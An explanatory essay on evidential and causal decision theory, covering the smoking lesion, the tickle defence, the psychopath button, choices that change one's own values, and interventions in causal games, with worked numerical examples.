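In the causal graph, observing the desire blocks the back-door path that runs from smoking through the desire and the lesion to cancer.

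Jeffrey proposed a related test called ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it scores at least as well as any alternative on the supposition that you have decided to do it. With D_A for the decision to do A, the score of an alternative B is

V(B | D_A) = Σ P(S | B & D_A) × V(B & S)

To apply the test, you have to imagine deciding on one act and doing another, so suppose that someone who has decided to smoke sometimes can't find a match, and someone who has decided not to sometimes lights up absent-mindedly. These slips have nothing to do with the lesion. If you have decided to smoke, your chance of cancer is 47% whether or not you find a match, so smoking scores −37 and failing to smoke scores −47. If you have decided not to smoke, your chance is 23%, so not smoking scores −23 and smoking by accident scores −13. Only smoking is therefore ratifiable. This is true even if you haven't noticed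 your desire to smoke, because your decision already gives you whatever evidence the act would.

*Metatickles and Ratificationism* classes the tickle defence as leaving EDT unrevised and ratificationism as a conservative revision. EDT needs the revision because abstaining still has the higher ordinary score, −23 against −37, for anyone who hasn't noticed what she wants.

### How well do you have to know yourself?

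The defence works only if you know your own desires well. Suppose you have only a vague urge to smoke, and such urges match people's real desires 90% of the time. Among people with the urge, 49.6% of smokers get cancer but only 35% of non-smokers do, because a non-smoker with the urge is more likely to have a misleading one. Smoking scores −39.6 and abstaining −35, so EDT still favours abstaining. If urges match desires 99% of the time, the scores are −40 and −47.5, and EDT favours smoking.

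David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is demanding too, since few people can weigh every relevant causal relationship. This reply is fair as a comparison of ideals, but it doesn't help somebody with a 90% urge, who gets good advice from CDT but not from EDT.

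The defence also assumes that the lesion affects smoking only through desire. If it sometimes makes people's hands reach for a cigarette whatever they want, smoking is evidence of the lesion even among people with identical desires, though one might doubt that such a reach is a choice. A subtler possibility is that the cause affects how people reason. *Did EDT get it right all along?* distinguishes genes by whether they change the agent's utility function, her information or her decision theory. If you know your utility function, your choice stops being evidence of the gene only if the gene acts through that function alone. The same essay adapts Caspar Oesterheld's "Two-Boxing Gene", a medical version of Newcomb's problem. If such a gene works by making two-boxing arguments sound convincing, you can't tell whether you have it from how much you like money, and would need to know which arguments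 will convince you.

Evidential decision theory can't evaluate an act that you are certain not to do. So you must know enough about yourself that the act reveals nothing more about what you want, but not so much that you can predict the act with certainty. The comparison in the table is possible because 50 people want to smoke but don't.

If everybody in the smoking lesion problem followed evidential decision theory (EDT) and abstained, people with the lesion would smoke no more than anyone else, and there would be no correlation. The statistics about smoking and the lesion therefore have to come from people who choose differently from you, and you may have little reason to apply them to yourself.

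Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, uses the tickle defence for cases like the smoking lesion. Schwarz reports that Ahmed goes through the supposedly realistic Newcomb problems and rejects all but versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where EDT's advice to cooperate isn't obviously wrong. The tickle defence is a good answer to the charge that EDT gives ordinary people terrible medical advice, because they can usually tell whether they want a cigarette. It may not work for an agent with worse access to its own preferences.

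### Robots that don't know what they like

Abram Demski, an AI researcher, designed such an agent in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017). One part of his robot holds its beliefs and has no access to its utility function. The other part combines those beliefs with the utility function to score each act. The first part receives no information about this scoring, so there is no tickle.

Half of the robots love smoking and value it at 10, while the other half value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and will destroy them all whether or not they smoke. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot knows all this except which kind it is, and each very occasionally smokes by accident.

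Robots that dislike smoking smoke only by accident. For the smoke-lovers, EDT's advice depends on how often other smoke-lovers smoke. If they too smoked only by accident, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover, so each would do better to smoke. But if they all smoked, a robot that smoked would face almost certain destruction, and abstaining would be better. They therefore settle on a rate at which smoking and abstaining score the same. With equal numbers of each kind, this happens when smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others. Smoke-lovers are then 60% of the robots that smoke, so smoking scores 10 − 60 = −50. Because almost no robot smokes, about half of those that abstain are smoke-lovers, so abstaining also scores about −50.

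So if the others smoke once in a million choices, the smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 times in a million. They almost never smoke, and the hunter still destroys every one of them. Under CDT they would smoke and be 10 better off. Choosing a rule in advance, as updateless EDT does, doesn't help either, since Demski sees no useful standpoint from which the robots would know even less. This seems to be what Lewis meant when he complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) argues that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem was the wrong example, because some of EDT's rivals also take one box.

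A reply to Demski reverses the result. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover on the hunter's list of robots to destroy and −90 to a smoke-lover not on it, while other robots would always hate smoking. Abstaining is worth 0. A smoke-lover that uses CDT gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list, scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, and abstains. But it is on the list and would have gained 10 by smoking. EDT correctly recommends smoking, because only smoke-lovers ever choose to smoke, so the choice is evidence that the robot is on the list. Another commenter defends CDT's answer, arguing that a robot with no insight into itself should act on the odds it has. A human in that position might notice a "tickle", her own pleasure at the idea of smoking.

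According to the same reply, the problem lies in how the robots calculate. The smoke-lover's scoring utility gives smoking 10, but its beliefs treat its own preference variable as unknown. In effect, it multiplies the chance that it dislikes smoking by the payoff of a robot that loves it. A consistent calculation would use −1 for the possibility that it dislikes smoking. Both kinds of robot would then do the same calculation and reach the same answer, so the choice would reveal nothing about their preferences. But no robot could then act on its own tastes. With equal numbers of each kind, smoking would gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 on average, so even the robots that dislike it would smoke.

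### Deliberating until the act is no longer news

So far the agent either has a tickle or doesn't. But people often find out what they want by thinking about it, and their estimate of what they will choose changes as they do. Brian Skyrms modelled this process for Newcomb's problem. You begin with some probability x of taking both boxes. If one-boxing currently scores higher, x falls, and if two-boxing scores higher, it rises. As you learn about yourself, your act becomes weaker evidence about the prediction. Skyrms assumed that it is no evidence at all once you are certain what you will do.

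Let g be the probability of a full box given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. Under EDT, the expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by $1,000,000 × g − $1,000, so EDT favors one-boxing when g is above 0.001. Suppose g is 0.98 when you are evenly undecided and shrinks in proportion to x(1 − x), where x is your current probability of two-boxing. If you start undecided, you lean further towards one-boxing until x is about 0.026%. At that point g is 0.001, both acts have the same expected payoff, and deliberation stops. In Skyrms's words, you are "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". You end up two-boxing only if you start out almost certain that you will.

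This is a problem for the tickle defence, which was supposed to make EDT agree with CDT. But Huttegger points out that it is odd to stop deliberating merely because the two scores are equal, since your act is still evidence about the box and you therefore have more to learn about yourself. In his model, g keeps shrinking whatever x is. You may lean towards taking one box at first, but you switch once g falls below 0.001, and you end up certain to take both.

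The repair depends on what Huttegger calls integrity, meaning that your choice is based purely on your beliefs, your utilities and a decision rule you endorse. If you think the predictor knows something about how you choose that you could never discover by reflection, g may never get small enough, and EDT may still have you take one box. Huttegger considers this position uncomfortable for an agent, but not irrational. The usual story of Newcomb's problem puts you in this position if the predictor's 99% accuracy is supposed to hold even after you have finished thinking.

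### The psychopath button

In 2007 Andy Egan described a problem in which CDT seems to give terrible advice. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. He is fairly sure he isn't one, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul isn't a psychopath |
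|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so under CDT Paul uses his present probability p that he is one. Pressing scores 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p, which is positive if p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. Suppose he thinks he is 95% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 1% likely if he doesn't, and that there is a 4% chance he will press. Then p is 4.8% and pressing scores 4.8, so it seems he should press under CDT. Under EDT he uses the 95% figure instead, so pressing scores 10 − 104.5 = −94.5 and he leaves the button alone, as most people think he should.

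Ratifiability doesn't settle the matter, because neither act is ratifiable. If Paul has decided to press, p is 95%, and he would do better not to. If he has decided not to press, p is 1%, and pressing would score 8.9.

Like the smoking lesion, the case requires a chooser who doesn't know himself very well. If Paul could tell from his feelings whether he was a psychopath, he would learn nothing more from pressing, and EDT and CDT would agree.

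### Settling on a stable state

Many causal decision theorists reply that Paul stopped thinking too soon. On this view, which draws on Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, CDT should use the beliefs Paul has once he has considered everything he can learn by deliberating, including what his own inclinations suggest about him. With p at 4%, he leans towards pressing. But if he becomes 50% confident that he will press, p rises to 48% and pressing scores −42.8, so he leans against it. He settles when he is about 8.6% confident that he will press. At that point p is 1/11 and both acts score 0, so he has no reason to lean either way. Schwarz accordingly holds that CDT requires a rational agent to become undecided, and unsure whether he is a psychopath, rather than to decide to press.

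Joyce holds that once Paul's beliefs have settled, he may choose either act, because both have the same expected utility. Critics consider this hardly better than advising him to press, because 95% of those who use this permission to press will die. When a problem has several stable states, Schwarz also doubts that all of them are acceptable, and leans towards allowing only the best.

Another defence of CDT is to accept its advice to press the button. Williamson's *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* argues that the button is no counterexample for anyone who accepts what causal decision theorists say about Newcomb's problem. They already hold that an act can be very bad news and still be right, and the main objection to pressing is that it would be very bad news. Even Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan's cases,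 including the button, don't either.

The cases differ, however. A two-boxer who has made up his mind still thinks, by CDT's own standard, that two boxes are better than one. But once Paul has made up his mind to press, CDT scores pressing at −94.5. Both decisions give the chooser bad news, but in Paul's case the news also changes which act is good.

Critics also dislike some consequences of deliberating to a stable state. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) discuss a man whom Death will meet tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will go and is almost never wrong. Ahmed added the option of choosing by a coin toss that Death can't predict. Suppose survival is worth 1,000 and using the coin subtracts 1. The man's beliefs settle when he thinks that he and Death are each equally likely to go to either city. Each city then scores 500 and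 the coin scores 499, so CDT recommends against the coin. Yet the man knows that half of those who use the coin survive and almost everyone else dies. He is nearly certain that Death will be in whichever city he chooses without the coin, but CDT scores each city separately, using a 50% chance that Death is there.

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells make a similar complaint about cases with a safe option. In their example, you can take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in box B if she expected you to take A, $100 in box A if she expected you to take B, and $50 in each if she expected you to take the envelope. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so whatever you believe about the prediction, at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope, even though people who choose a box usually get nothing.

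Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, answers that CDT gives this advice only to people who are neutral about risk. A causal decision theorist can either adopt a risk-averse version of the theory or say that the wish to play safe is irrational. Risk aversion favors the envelope while you are unsure what you will do. If you value money by its square root, an even chance of $100 is worth 5 and the envelope's $40 is worth about 6.3. But once you are certain that you will take the envelope, you should also be nearly certain that each box holds $50, and no degree of risk aversion makes $40 better than a nearly certain $50. With these values, the envelope is better only if you think there is less than about a 64% chance that the predictor expected you to take it.

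## How should people value a choice that changes their own values?

The smokers and robots in the previous examples wanted the same things whatever they chose. But someone who moves to the country may come to love the quiet, and someone who has a child may come to care less about evenings with friends. If a choice will change what you want, you have to decide which of your preferences to judge it by.

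Suppose you must settle in the city or the country for good. You now score a city life 4 and a country life 3, but you know that living in either place will change your scores. Here are two ways they might change:

| Who is scoring | City life | Country life |
|---|---|---|
| You now, in both cases | 4 | 3 |
| Self-frustrating case: you, after moving to the city | 2 | 5 |
| Self-frustrating case: you, after moving to the country | 5 | 2 |
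| Self-reinforcing case: you, after moving to the city | 5 | 2 |
| Self-reinforcing case: you, after moving to the country | 2 | 9 |

Hare and Hedden (2015) introduced these labels in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*. A decision is self-frustrating if you will regret whichever option you choose, and self-reinforcing if you will be glad of whichever you choose.

Your later taste is a preference variable that your choice affects, like the friend's taste for jazz. What philosophers dispute is how it should enter the scoring utility. They have defended three main rules:

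- Score each life by what you want now. The city wins in both cases, 4 to 3.
- Score each life by what you would want if you were living it. The self-frustrating case is a tie, 2 to 2, and the country wins the self-reinforcing case, 9 to 5.
- Score each life by a weighted mix of the two. With equal weights, the city wins the self-frustrating case, 3 to 2.5, and the country wins the self-reinforcing case, 6 to 4.5.

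### Deciding by what you want now

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so paying the £50 on the basis of his present tastes seems wasteful.

One reply is that this misdescribes what Erik wants. Derek Parfit discussed desires that are conditional on their own persistence, where you want something only if you will still want it when you get it. Erik presumably wants thrills on that condition, so even by his present values he should keep the money.

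Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points out that ideals are different. He wants to be honest in the future even if he has by then stopped caring about honesty. Pettigrew also gives a pension example, which he compares to Parfit's case of a Russian nobleman. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but he knows that once he retires he will want the money to go to his children. By his present values he should sign, even though the agreement will still bind him after his values change.

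A defender of the first rule can say that if Fernando cares about his later wishes, his present scores already take them into account. But the rule also allows people who don't care what they will want later to ignore those wishes, which its critics think is unfair to their later selves.

### Deciding by what you would want then

Bykvist defends the second rule. In a grid with a row for each self and a column for each life, he compares only the numbers on the diagonal, where the self and the life match. He argues that how good a life is for you doesn't depend on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it.

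This conflicts with a principle that sounds hard to deny. If you would prefer the city whichever life you led, then surely the city is better for you. Bykvist calls this Dominance and tests it on a grid like this one, where positive numbers mean that you favour a life, negative numbers that you dislike it, and zero that you are indifferent:

| | City life | Country life |
|---|---|---|
| You, after moving to the city | 0 | −2 |
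| You, after moving to the country | 8 | 6 |

If you are choosing between life in the city and life in the country, you might prefer the city whichever you chose, yet feel nothing about your life there and be glad of your life in the country. Bykvist concludes that the country is better for you in this case. He therefore rejects Dominance, the principle that an option is better for you if you would prefer it whichever option you chose.

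An example from Pettigrew makes this easier to accept. A cafeteria offers two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and you get the ice cream. You will prefer chocolate ice cream to sorbet whichever menu you choose, but you should obviously choose the first menu.

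Dominance can also go round in a circle. Add a third option, the coast, and suppose your preferences would be:

- In the city: coast, then city, then country.
- In the country: city, then country, then coast.
- On the coast: country, then coast, then city.

The city self and the country self both prefer the city to the country. The country self and the coast self both prefer the country to the coast, and the coast self and the city self both prefer the coast to the city. So by Dominance the ranking of the three lives is circular, although no single self has circular preferences.

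Someone might object that the second rule ignores regret. Bykvist answers that the scores are for whole lives, so if you would spend your years in the country pining for the city, your score for the country already reflects that.

Brainwashing is a harder case for the rule. If a drug made you adore life in a bare cell, the rule would give the cell a high score. Bykvist assumes that only rational, autonomous and authentic preferences count, which presumably excludes a preference caused by the drug. But then much depends on which changes of taste are autonomous, and it is not clear whether a liking for the country that develops gradually over twenty years qualifies.

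### Giving each self a share

Pettigrew compares a person to a corporation whose members are her selves at different times. Whichever self is making the decision is the chief executive for the moment and should act for all of them. On his rule, an act a scores

V(a) = Σ Pᵃ(s) × [α₁U₁(a & s) + … + αₙUₙ(a & s)]

Each state s includes what you would value at each time. Uᵢ is your utility function at time i in that state, αᵢ is the weight given to your self at that time, and the weights add up to 1. Pᵃ(s) is your present probability for s, supposing that you do a. Pettigrew averages the utilities but not the probabilities, because he thinks a rational person's present beliefs already take proper account of what she knows about her beliefs at other times, while her present values don't do the same for her values at other times.

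The mix can break ties that the second rule leaves. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but waiting three months removes that risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she had that one, so the second rule scores the two choices equally. But she now much prefers to have a child without the disease, so Pettigrew's rule favors waiting.

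"I'll be glad I did it" is a poor argument because it compares the later self's score for her own life with her score for the life she didn't lead, and neither Pettigrew's rule nor Bykvist's uses the second score.

Pettigrew sets the weights using Parfit's view that connectedness between selves often matters more than their being the same person. A later self gets more weight if she shares more of your memories, beliefs and values. A past self may also earn some weight by having made sacrifices for you. In the self-reinforcing case, with the same weights for both lives, the country is the better choice unless your present self has more than 80% of the weight. If moving to the country would leave your later self with little connection to who you are now, you might reasonably give your present self that much weight and stay in the city.

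Pettigrew argues for weighted averages on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from any self's scores than it has to be. If we measure by straight-line distance, then for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, some alternative is closer to every self's scores.

The main objection, which he takes from the philosopher Hild, is that the advice can depend on how finely you describe the outcomes. Maura and Noni can stay at home, which is worth 0 to both, or see a film called *Washington*. Maura would score a biopic of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and Noni would score them the other way round. Maura is 75% sure it is a biopic, and Noni is 75% sure it is a drama. Each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, so if the outcome is just "see *Washington*", their average is 1 and they should go. But if you average their utilities for each kind of film, you get −1 for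 both, and they should stay at home.

Pettigrew concedes that his rule for selves has the same problem. He answers by describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of your selves will ever care about. Further detail won't change any self's utilities, so the advice is stable. This seems right in principle, but it requires you to know what your future selves will care about.

### Experiences you can't judge in advance

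The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that you often can't know how to value such a choice. In a summary of her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2019) imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire but can find out what it is like only by becoming one. Villiger explains in *Transformative Experience* that such an experience can transform you by teaching you something you couldn't have learned otherwise and by radically changing your point of view. Paul thinks that having a child can do both.

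Each kind of change causes its own difficulty. If you can't know what a life is like, you have no score to put in the table. If your point of view will change, you have to choose which self's values to use, which is the problem the three rules address. In a commentary on Paul's book, Bykvist describes this as a choice between consulting your present, career-driven self and the family-oriented person you expect to become once you have a child.

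*Expecting the Unexpected* answers the first difficulty by arguing that new experiences usually resemble some you have had, which is often enough to give you probabilities for how good they would be. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that you would score a country life 9 once you were living it, and a 40% chance that you would score it 2. Its expected score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, which is still higher than the city's 5. Pettigrew's formula handles this without change because his states include what you would come to value.

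Paul doubts that you should make an irreversible choice on the testimony of others, even if every vampire you know is delighted. She proposes instead that "you decide whether you want to discover how your life will unfold" (quoted in Philosophy Break). This gives you something to weigh, but it doesn't help much when you are choosing between two unfamiliar lives, since you would discover something in either. For parenthood at least, the probabilities look like a better guide, because so many people have tried it and their experiences vary so much.

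### Acting on desires you expect to lose

Perhaps a rational person shouldn't get into this position at all. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, formulates a principle called Desire Reflection, which requires your present desire for something to equal the desire you expect to have for it later:

Desirability now of X = expected value now of the desirability later of X

You can still expect your tastes to change. You may prefer bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But you may not prefer a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will prefer an orange for that same lunch.

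Arntzenius supports the principle with a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to you but together leave you poorer. Suppose you have a standing order that will bring you orange juice the day after tomorrow. Today you would pay 10 cents to switch to coffee, but tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to switch back. A merchant can collect 20 cents from you and deliver the juice you were going to get anyway. Arntzenius admits that you can refuse the first trade if you see this coming, but he still finds such foreseeable reversals worrying.

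In the self-frustrating case, you violate the principle if you expect to move to the city, because you prefer it now but know that you will soon prefer the country. You could comply by changing what you want now or by preventing the later change, and the principle gives you no reason to choose one over the other. If you expect to move to the country, you satisfy the principle, because you will still prefer the city after the move. Your scores will change, but Arntzenius requires them to match only on some suitable scale, and dividing the later scores by 3 and adding 7/3 makes them 4 and 3 again. You would still regret the move, so satisfying the principle doesn't always protect you from regret.

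Some philosophers deny that any fundamental requirement of rationality links a person's attitudes at different times. *Diachronic Norms of Rationality* discusses this view, and Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, sets out to rebut money-pump arguments. Pettigrew also argues that you can be exploitable without being irrational. A merchant can make money by trading with two people who want different things, even if neither is making a mistake.

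Arntzenius relies only on a weaker principle, that new evidence alone shouldn't lead to violations. You should follow the advice of a friend who has your values and more information, so you should also defer to a later self who differs from you only in knowing more. He uses this principle against EDT. Mary is playing Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is 90% reliable. One box contains $10 or nothing, and the other contains $1. Under EDT, one-boxing scores 9 and two-boxing scores 2. She types in her choice and later sees what is in the boxes, by which time she isn't sure what she typed. Whatever she sees, EDT now scores two-boxing 1 higher than one-boxing, and she knew beforehand that it would. CDT favours two-boxing both before and after she looks.

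A reply called *Desire Reflection* restates the principle to say that, supposing you will rationally come to value an act at x, you should value it at x now. This version follows from the corresponding principle about beliefs, and EDT seems to satisfy it. For example, EDT already values one-boxing at 10 on the supposition that Mary will see the $10. In either form, though, the weaker principle covers only changes that come from learning, so it places no limit on your choice between the city and the country if your tastes change for some other reason.

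### Dividing by three

The second rule chose the country by 9 to 5, but the 9 and the 5 come from different selves. A utility function represents someone's preferences, including preferences between gambles, equally well if you multiply all its numbers by the same positive amount or add the same amount to each. If we divide the country self's scores by 3, she scores the city 2/3 and the country 3, and she still makes all the same choices. But the second rule now chooses the city, 5 to 3.

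The third rule has the same weakness. After the division, the country scores 3 regardless of the weights, and the city scores between 4 and 5. Only the first rule avoids this problem, because it uses a single self's numbers.

The zero point of a self's scale matters as well as the unit. If you subtract 5 from each of the country self's original scores, she scores the city −3 and the country 4, and the second rule again chooses the city, 5 to 4. This happens because, as Pettigrew shows, the choice determines which selves there will be, so adding a constant to the country self's scores changes only the country life's score. In a fixed group that votes by adding up scores, adding a constant to one member's scores would raise every option equally and leave the winner unchanged. Arntzenius mentions the worry that such comparisons across times are meaningless but takes no position on it.

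### What choices can reveal about the scale

Economists have a similar problem with state-dependent utility, where the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which you get it. Let the state be your future taste, and suppose for now that you can't influence it. A garden is worth something to you only if you come to love the country, and a theatre subscription only if you come to love the city. Here are two accounts of your beliefs and values:

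| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a country taste | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a city taste | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Utility of the garden, given a country taste | 2 | 6 |
| Utility of the subscription, given a city taste | 4 | 4 |
| Score of the garden | 1 | 1.5 |
| Score of the subscription | 2 | 3 |

The second account halves the probability of a country taste and triples the utilities that go with it. If an option is worth u given a country taste and v given a city taste, it scores 0.5u + 0.5v on the first account and 0.25 × 3u + 0.75v on the second, which is always 1.5 times as much. You would therefore make the same choices on both accounts, so nobody could tell from your choices whether you think a country taste is fairly likely or think it unlikely but give its satisfaction three times the value.

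Dreze and Rustichini, in their survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, report this result for what they call games against nature, which they contrast with moral hazard, where a person's hidden acts can alter the chances of the states. Suppose you already have both the garden and the subscription, and you can take a free course that makes a country taste slightly more likely. On the first account you should avoid the course, because a country taste would bring you 2 instead of 4, but on the second you should take it, because a country taste would bring you 6 instead of 4. So your decision about the course shows which account is wrong. Dreze and Rustichini find that such choices fully determine your probabilities if you can shift the chances of the states freely enough, and partly determine them otherwise.

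This doesn't fix the second rule. The rule is supposed to guide decisions about whether to acquire a taste, so you can't derive the scale from what you end up deciding. Your decision would also show only how you now value the two futures, not how strongly your later self would feel.

Another approach is to ask hypothetical questions. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. Suppose we stipulate that the two tastes are equally likely. You would still choose the subscription on the first account, 2 to 1, but switch to the garden on the second, 3 to 2. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that the method depends on an arbitrary choice of stipulated probability and so doesn't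 guarantee a unique answer.

Karni and Schmeidler proposed an alternative in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980). In a generalised version from 2016, which has the same title, the person also ranks lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome, such as loving the country and having a garden. Within any one state, this ranking must agree with her ordinary preferences. Together, the two rankings determine unique probabilities for the states that matter to her. But the method assumes that she has preferences about which taste to have, and it has to rely on what she says they are, because nobody can actually offer her such a lottery.

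### Putting two selves on one scale

Pettigrew thinks the strength of a desire is real and measurable. The more strongly you want something, the more disappointed you are when you don't get it and the more you will risk for it. He measures this strength by the gambles a person would accept. *Value of risk in transformative experience* objects that this method runs into trouble if some of the risk in a transformative experience is valuable in itself. Even if the method works, it gives each self her own scale, and one still has to connect the scales.

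The economist John Harsanyi proposed doing this by empathy. You imagine being each person in each situation, rank the combinations, and then consider gambles between them. Suppose you would be indifferent between being a city-lover in the city for certain and a gamble with a 3/7 chance of being a country-lover in the country and a 4/7 chance of being a country-lover in the city. The country-lover scores 9 in the country and 2 in the city, so the city-lover's life in the city scores 3/7 × 9 + 4/7 × 2 = 5, and the original table was right. This method assumes that you can imagine the other self accurately, which Paul denies for the most important cases. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, accept that such preferences make sense but doubt that they are a promising basis for comparing how well off people are.

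The zero-one rule, which requires no imagination to apply, gives every self's worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 1. It assumes that everyone's best outcome is equally good for them. If the city and the country are the only outcomes, the self-reinforcing case becomes a tie, 1 to 1. Suppose the country self starts dreaming of a private island, which she would have scored 16 on her original scale. Her score for the country drops to (9 − 2)/(16 − 2) = 0.5, and if the city self still likes the city best, the city wins, 1 to 0.5. Pettigrew rejects the rule because he thinks daydreams shouldn't make your life worse in this way.

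One might instead look for things that both selves value equally. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested this for comparing moral theories, which often agree on many things. Suppose you prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and moving to the country won't change that. If each flavour had the same utility for both selves, those two utilities would fix a common scale for all the others. Pettigrew replies that no complete outcome keeps its value, since every complete outcome includes where you live. Eating chocolate ice cream doesn't keep its value either, because after the move you would be eating it in the country, which you would then like more.

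The difference that chocolate makes may stay the same, which would give the two scales a common unit but not a common zero. Bykvist's grid suggests putting the zero where you neither favour nor dislike your life. With that zero, the second rule can sometimes work without a common unit, because a life you would favour ranks above one you would dislike however you stretch either scale. But when you would favour both lives, as in the self-reinforcing case, the rule needs the common unit too. Pettigrew doubts that indifference marks the same level for different people, though the assumption that it does may be safer for two selves of one person.

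His own solution is to compare a change over time with a difference at one time. Suppose that before you moved, you scored living in the country with chocolate ice cream 4 and with vanilla 3. Afterwards you judge that living there with chocolate has gained as much value as the old gap between the two flavours. Your new score for it on the old scale is then 5. One more comparison of this kind, about a different outcome, fixes both the unit and the zero. You don't need to know the absolute strength of any of your desires, but you do have to remember accurately how you used to feel. You can make the comparison directly only after you have moved, so while you are still deciding, you have to predict its result.

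## What would happen in a game if the other player wanted something else?

The friend in the jazz example had a taste but no decision to make. In a game, the other person acts on what she wants, and you choose partly by predicting what she will do, so a change in her preferences can change both her choice and yours.

Suppose Row and Column choose at the same time. Row plays U or D, and Column plays L or R. Row's payoffs are:

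| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 3 | 0 |
| Row plays D | 2 | 1 |

Column gets 1 for playing L and 0 for playing R, whatever Row does. So she plays L, and Row's best reply is U, which gives him 3. U and L form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. What would Row get if Column wanted R instead?

### Where a want goes in the graph

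*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops causal games to answer such questions. The graph of a causal game contains decisions and utilities for several players. Here it has Row's act, Column's act and a utility for each player, with arrows from both acts to both utilities. A decision has no equation until the player adopts a decision rule.

They then add a second layer of nodes, with one for the decision rule behind each decision and one for the parameters of each utility, here the numbers in that player's payoff table. The parameters of Column's utility are a preference variable, and Row's payoff table is the scoring utility. To make Column want R, you intervene on her parameters by swapping her 1 and 0, and you leave Row's table unchanged.

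Arrows run into a player's decision rule from whatever the player would need to know to choose a good rule. Row needs to know his own payoffs and Column's rule. He doesn't need to know her payoffs, because once he knows how she will play, her reasons make no difference to him. Column's preferences therefore influence Row's choice only through what he expects her to do.

In general, each player's rule depends on the other's, so the arrows between the two rules form a loop. The jazz model had no loops, and its background numbers determined everything else, but they may not do so in a game. Hammond and colleagues therefore replace the equation for each decision rule with a list of the rules that would be acceptable given everything else. If "acceptable" means a best reply, and each player makes only one decision, the solutions are the Nash equilibria.

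### Who finds out?

Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the players fix their decision rules from interventions made afterwards. In the first case, you change the game and then solve it. In the second, you solve the original game and then change it. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, also allow changes that some players can adapt to and others can't. The possibilities for Column's new preference include these:

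| Who adapts | What they play | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | D and R | 1 |
| Only Column | U and R | 0 |
| Neither player | U and L | 3 |

If both players adapt to Column's new preference, Row expects her to play R and switches to D. If only Column adapts, she plays R while Row still plays U. If neither adapts, Column has already settled on L, and her preference changes too late to affect Row.

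Row might also learn of the change after Column's rule is fixed. If he wrongly expects her to act on her new preference, he plays D against L and gets 2. If he knows that she can't, he plays U and gets 3. So every number in Row's table is a possible answer to the question of what he would get if Column wanted R. Evidence about the original game can't settle the question, which has no single answer until you specify who adapts and what Row believes about it.

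Hammond and colleagues stress that the distinction is about information, not the order of events. Column's tastes might have changed years ago, but if Row hasn't heard, he will still play U.

Telling only one player about a change can make the combined outcome worse. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, Alice and Bob are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each serves one year if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Both defect, for a total of four years. Suppose somebody tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. In the game Alice thinks they are playing, mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. If she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and Bob defects as before, their combined sentence averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years.

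The offer of a lighter sentence thus adds half a year. It doesn't matter whether the offer is genuine, because Bob defects and so nobody benefits from it. But the example works only if Alice thinks Bob has heard the news too. If she knew he hadn't, she would expect him to defect and would defect herself.

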